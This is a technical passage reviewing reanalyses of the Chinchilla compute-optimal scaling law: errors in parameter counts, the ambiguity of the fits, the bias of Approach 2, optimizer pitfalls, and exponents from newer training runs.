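Forecasts of distant capabilities are the most sensitive to the fit. *Now this is forecasting*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Epoch's method, describes how Epoch used the Chinchilla law to predict when language models would reach human-level performance at scientific tasks. Such a forecast depends on how closely a model can imitate human text, and therefore on the gap between its loss and the irreducible loss E. To come within 0.05 nats of E, a compute-optimal model needs 9.5×10^27 FLOP by the unrounded published fit but 3.6×10^26 by the refit, about 27 times less. Other things being equal, the correction therefore makes the predicted date earlier. But the refit's standard error for E is 0.03 nats, more than half of that 0.05-nat gap, so its compute estimate is very uncertain.

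## What later reanalyses and new training runs show

Researchers have since tested the refit in three ways. Some have fitted the same reconstructed runs again, which shows how much the result depends on fitting choices but can't reveal a fault in DeepMind's training. Others have tried the fitting methods on simulated data, where they know the true optimum. A third group has trained new models, which is the only way to show whether about 20 tokens per parameter holds for other text and architectures. Their results vary widely.

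### Fitting the same runs again

The Chinchilla paper lists the parameter count and network dimensions of each of its 50 models. Schaeffer and colleagues recalculated the counts from the dimensions with a standard formula, and none of the 50 results matched the printed count. The average difference was 7.4 percent and the largest 15.2 percent. A modified formula, with five weight matrices in each attention layer instead of the usual four, reproduced 44 of the printed counts.

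The optimal ratio stays near 20 with all three sets of counts and changes little with scale. For every tenfold increase in compute, it falls by 1.25 with the printed counts, 1.05 with the modified formula and 0.57 with the standard one. Even at the fastest of these rates, the ratio falls only from 20 to 15 over a 10,000-fold increase in compute, which is well within the refit's uncertainty.

Schaeffer and colleagues then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways, to find out how wrong they could be:

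- Multiplying every count by the same factor moves the ratio but leaves it flat across budgets. By the loss formula, counts that are all 15 percent too high would lower the ratio by about 13 percent.
- Random errors widen the confidence intervals and push the ratio up, but they add no clear trend.
- Adding or subtracting a constant does create a trend. With constants of up to 40 million parameters, almost the size of the smallest model, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48. Combined with the refit's β, the lowest value would halve the ratio with every tenfold increase in compute, and the highest would raise it by 37 percent.
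- Stretching or compressing the range of model sizes also creates a trend. If the counts grow as the true size to the power s, the fitted exponent is α/s. An s of 0.5 would double the ratio with every tenfold increase in compute.

The third distortion resembles a real disagreement, because leaving out embedding parameters removes a larger share of a small model than of a large one. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can still rely on Chinchilla's advice. Their tests support this only for changes to parameter counts, since they altered nothing else in the data.

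The choice of runs matters more. To check their own software, Czech and colleagues fitted the formula to 217 of the reconstructed runs, those below 10^21 FLOP, with several objectives and programs. The exponent a came out between 0.557 and 0.567, and the coefficients imply only 6 to 8 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's budget. These coefficients resemble the ones Epoch got from all 245 runs, so the 217 probably include the five odd runs that Epoch left out. The results show that a careful fit to nearly the same data can give a ratio far below 20 tokens per parameter, though Czech and colleagues did not offer these fits as advice.

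Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, tested the formula against a small neural network that predicts loss from N and D without assuming power laws. They left out the five runs with the highest losses. On held-out runs, the network's average squared error was almost half that of the formula. They then used the network to find the best model size at each compute budget, and got exponents of a = 0.482 for the optimal model size and 0.504 for the optimal number of tokens. Their own fit of the formula gave 0.513 and 0.487, close to Epoch's refit.

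Both methods therefore imply that parameters and data should grow at about the same rate. This supports the refit, because the neural network doesn't depend on the formula being right. But the network's two exponents add up to slightly less than 1, when they should equal it, and Barkeshli and colleagues usually had to choose the range of budgets by hand. They also searched for optima only within the range of the data, so the result doesn't cover budgets as large as Chinchilla's.

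Separate curves fitted for each model size gave data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the formula assumes a single β. Some of this spread must be noise, since there are only about five runs per model size. If part of it is real, the fitted β is an average over the models in the sample, and there is less reason to trust it for much larger ones.

### Fits that agree on the data but not beyond it

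Two sets of coefficients can fit the same training runs almost equally well. One may have a higher irreducible loss and steeper exponents, the other a lower irreducible loss and gentler exponents. Within the range of the data the two curves nearly coincide, but at much larger compute budgets the first levels off while the second keeps falling. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, a term from statistics.

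They measured it on four datasets: 123 of the reconstructed Chinchilla runs, and runs from Meta's Llama 3, Apple and the open Delphi project. For each dataset, they ran Approach 3 from 3,125 starting points and recorded the fitting error it reached. They then searched for other coefficients with an equal or lower error that predicted the highest and lowest loss at 300 times the largest budget, always at 20 tokens per parameter. The two resulting curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute required to reach the same loss, depending on the dataset.

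For the Chinchilla runs, the difference is at least 14-fold. The largest of these runs used 3×10^21 FLOP, so the predictions are for about 9×10^23 FLOP, not far above Chinchilla's own budget. However, this uncertainty affects the loss and not the optimal ratio, which doesn't depend on E.

Part of the spread probably comes from the same fault that affected the published fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei also averaged the Huber loss and left SciPy's optimizer at its default settings. They checked the result with a second algorithm, which divides the space of coefficients into boxes, calculates a lower bound on the error in each box, and discards boxes that cannot contain the best fit. By this check, the standard fits had errors 2 to 180 percent above the lowest possible error. They do not connect this gap with the 2022 mistake or test whether summing the losses would close it. The optimizer stopping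 too early is a likely cause, though the coarse grid of starting points may have contributed.

Interpreting the spread requires knowing how far above the minimum each fit stopped. With 123 runs, the log-likelihood approximation used above puts a fit 2 percent above the minimum only 2.4 points below the best fit, which is too little to reject it. A fit 180 percent above the minimum is about 127 points below the best, and the data clearly rule it out. Stopping far above the minimum therefore lets extreme curves into the spread that proper convergence would exclude.

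Better optimization doesn't always remove the ambiguity. In an artificial example designed to be ambiguous, with ten noisy points, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits whose errors differed by less than 0.12 percent but whose compute predictions differed 75-fold. They lacked the computing budget to repeat the check for five coefficients at such small tolerances, so the size of the effect for Epoch's refit is unknown. Epoch's range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is more useful for choosing a model, although it assumes that the formula is correct.

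### Approach 2 has a bias of its own

Part of the case for the refit was that it agreed with Approaches 1 and 2. But Czech and colleagues found that Approach 2 can give the wrong optimum even with noise-free data, because the loss at a fixed budget is not exactly a parabola.

Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the optimal size. Near the optimum, the loss formula gives

L(w) ≈ L(0) + (k/2)[w² + (β − α)w³/3]

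where k is a positive constant. If α = β, the cubic term vanishes and the curve is symmetric to this order. Otherwise one side is steeper than the other, and the lowest point of a fitted parabola moves toward the shallower side. For model sizes spread evenly between w = −h and w = h, the shift is about (α − β)h²/10.

This asymmetry makes the estimated model size about 5 percent too large with the rounded published exponents and models from one-sixteenth to 16 times the optimal size. In simulations by Czech and colleagues, the recommended number of tokens was 5.1 percent too low under these conditions and 0.3 percent too low when the models ranged only from half to twice the optimum. The shift is the same at every budget, so it doesn't affect the exponent a. The shift is below 2 percent with the refit's nearly equal exponents, so asymmetry alone is a minor problem here.

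Off-centre sampling can cause larger errors. Researchers must choose the model sizes before they know the optimum, and if most of the models are too small or too large, the parabola follows one side of the curve and misplaces the minimum. This happens even when α = β. A constant offset shifts every optimum by the same factor, but an offset that grows with compute also changes the exponent, so the error grows with extrapolation. Czech and colleagues see signs of both in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

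For the Chinchilla data, they calculated that following Approach 2 at 5.8×10^23 FLOP would waste 37.9 percent of the compute, if an Approach 3 fit is taken as the truth. Removing off-centre points and budgets with poorly determined parabolas reduced this to 12.5 percent. These percentages measure how much the two methods disagree. The reference fit used the unfiltered runs, and their similar fits to 217 runs favour far fewer than 20 tokens per parameter. Still, the large drop after filtering suggests that much of the disagreement came from where the models had been sampled.

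Llama 3 shows a similar gap at a larger scale. For a budget of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, Approach 2 recommends about 60 percent more tokens than Approach 3 does from the same runs, and a model smaller by the same factor, so its ratio of tokens to parameters is about 2.6 times as high. Czech and colleagues estimate the resulting waste at 6.5 percent of the training compute, or $1.4 million. After filtering, the two approaches again give nearly the same estimates.

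The refit's agreement with Approach 2 is therefore weaker confirmation than it seemed in 2024. Approach 1 does not fit parabolas and still gives about 20 tokens per parameter, but it is not independent evidence either, because Approach 3 uses the runs from both of the other approaches.

### Why five coefficients are hard to fit

Approach 3 avoids the parabola, but its five coefficients affect the fitting error very unequally. On simulated data with α about three times β, Czech and colleagues found that the error around the best fit curved about 3.5×10^11 times as sharply in the steepest direction as in the flattest. The steep directions mostly change α and β, while the flat ones mostly change A and B. An optimizer can therefore fit the exponents and stop before it has found A and B, much as happened in 2022. But this ratio overstates the difficulty for the Chinchilla procedure, because that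 procedure searches over the logarithms of A and B.

Their remedy is to have the optimizer search only over the two exponents, α and β. Once these are fixed, the formula is linear in E, A and B, so ordinary least squares gives the best values of those three directly. In the same example, this reduces the ratio of curvatures to about 11. It also allows a finer grid, since 1,024 starting points cover 32 values of each exponent, compared with only four values of each coefficient when searching over all five.

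Czech and colleagues compared the methods on 9,216 noisy datasets with strongly unequal exponents and off-centre sampling. The largest error in a was 716 percent for Approach 2, 44 percent for Approach 3 as the Chinchilla paper specifies it, and 34 percent for the new method. Approach 3 is thus nearly as good as the new method when done properly. The new method also minimizes squared errors instead of the Huber loss, so outliers influence it more, and it doesn't determine which runs belong in the fit. Some of the estimates of 6 to 8 tokens per parameter come from this method.

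*(Mis)Fitting* adds evidence that the optimizer's starting point matters. A search started at the published coefficients returned almost the same coefficients, although the full grid of starting points led to a better fit. The paper suggests that there may be many local minima. Changing one of the optimizer's stopping thresholds made no useful difference, but the paper describes that threshold as applying to the change between steps, while the calculation for the 2022 error points to the gradient threshold.

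Readers of other scaling studies often cannot check for such problems. Of the 51 papers in the survey, 23 do not describe how they fitted their curves, and 15 do not explain how they counted parameters or compute. Only 19 provide analysis code.

### New training runs

In an early independent test, *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters on two public web datasets. They moved from Kaplan and colleagues' result to Chinchilla's, with an exponent near 0.5, by changing how they counted compute in the last layer, how long they raised the learning rate at the start, and how they tuned the optimizer at each size. *(Mis)Fitting* refitted their data and got a ratio similar to the Chinchilla paper's with all but one method of choosing starting points. This is good evidence, though only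 for small models, that the near-equal growth of parameters and data was not peculiar to DeepMind's runs.

The survey had less success with its own models, which had 12 million to 1 billion parameters. Fitting from the full grid gave the law furthest from Chinchilla's, and using one learning rate for all sizes instead of tuning it changed the result dramatically.

Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer models on FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection of educational web pages. Their fitted coefficients imply about 18 tokens per parameter at 10^18 FLOP, close to the usual rule. The formula's exponents give a = 0.58 for these runs, which means the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters falls with scale. Under the neural-network method, the ratio rises because parameters grow slightly more slowly than data.

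Czech and colleagues also collected exponents from other recent studies. The table includes the OLMo models of Merrill and colleagues (2025), the comparison of transformers with a recurrent network called xLSTM by Beck and colleagues (2025), and the language part of a multimodal study by Tong and colleagues (2026). It also includes experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues with maximal update parameterization (μP), which scales the initial weights and learning rates with a network's width. The last column is calculated from the exponents for parameters and data.

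| Training runs | Method | Exponent a | Change in optimal ratio per tenfold compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, transformer | Approach 3 | 0.458 | +21% |
| OLMo, hybrid | Approach 3 | 0.492 | +4% |
| Beck and colleagues, transformer | Approach 2 | 0.575 | −29% |
| Beck and colleagues, xLSTM | Approach 2 | 0.547 | −26% |
| Tong and colleagues, language | Approach 2 | 0.47 | +15% |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, μP | Neural network | 0.42 | +45% |
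| Epoch's refit | Approach 3 | 0.51 | −6% |

All of these exponents are well below Kaplan and colleagues' 0.73, but they still differ enough to matter. From 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, the optimal ratio would double under the OLMo transformer's exponent and fall to a quarter under the exponent for Beck and colleagues' transformer. The studies used different data, training settings and fitting methods, so we can't tell from the table which of these caused the difference. The exponents also show only how the ratio changes with compute, not its value.

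In 2026, the Delphi project used 81 training runs of up to 3.6×10^20 FLOP to fit its scaling law, then checked the predictions against seven larger runs of up to 10^23 FLOP. The larger runs test the predicted loss at the model sizes chosen for them, but testing the optimal ratio of tokens to parameters at 10^23 FLOP would require training several models of different sizes, each with that full budget.
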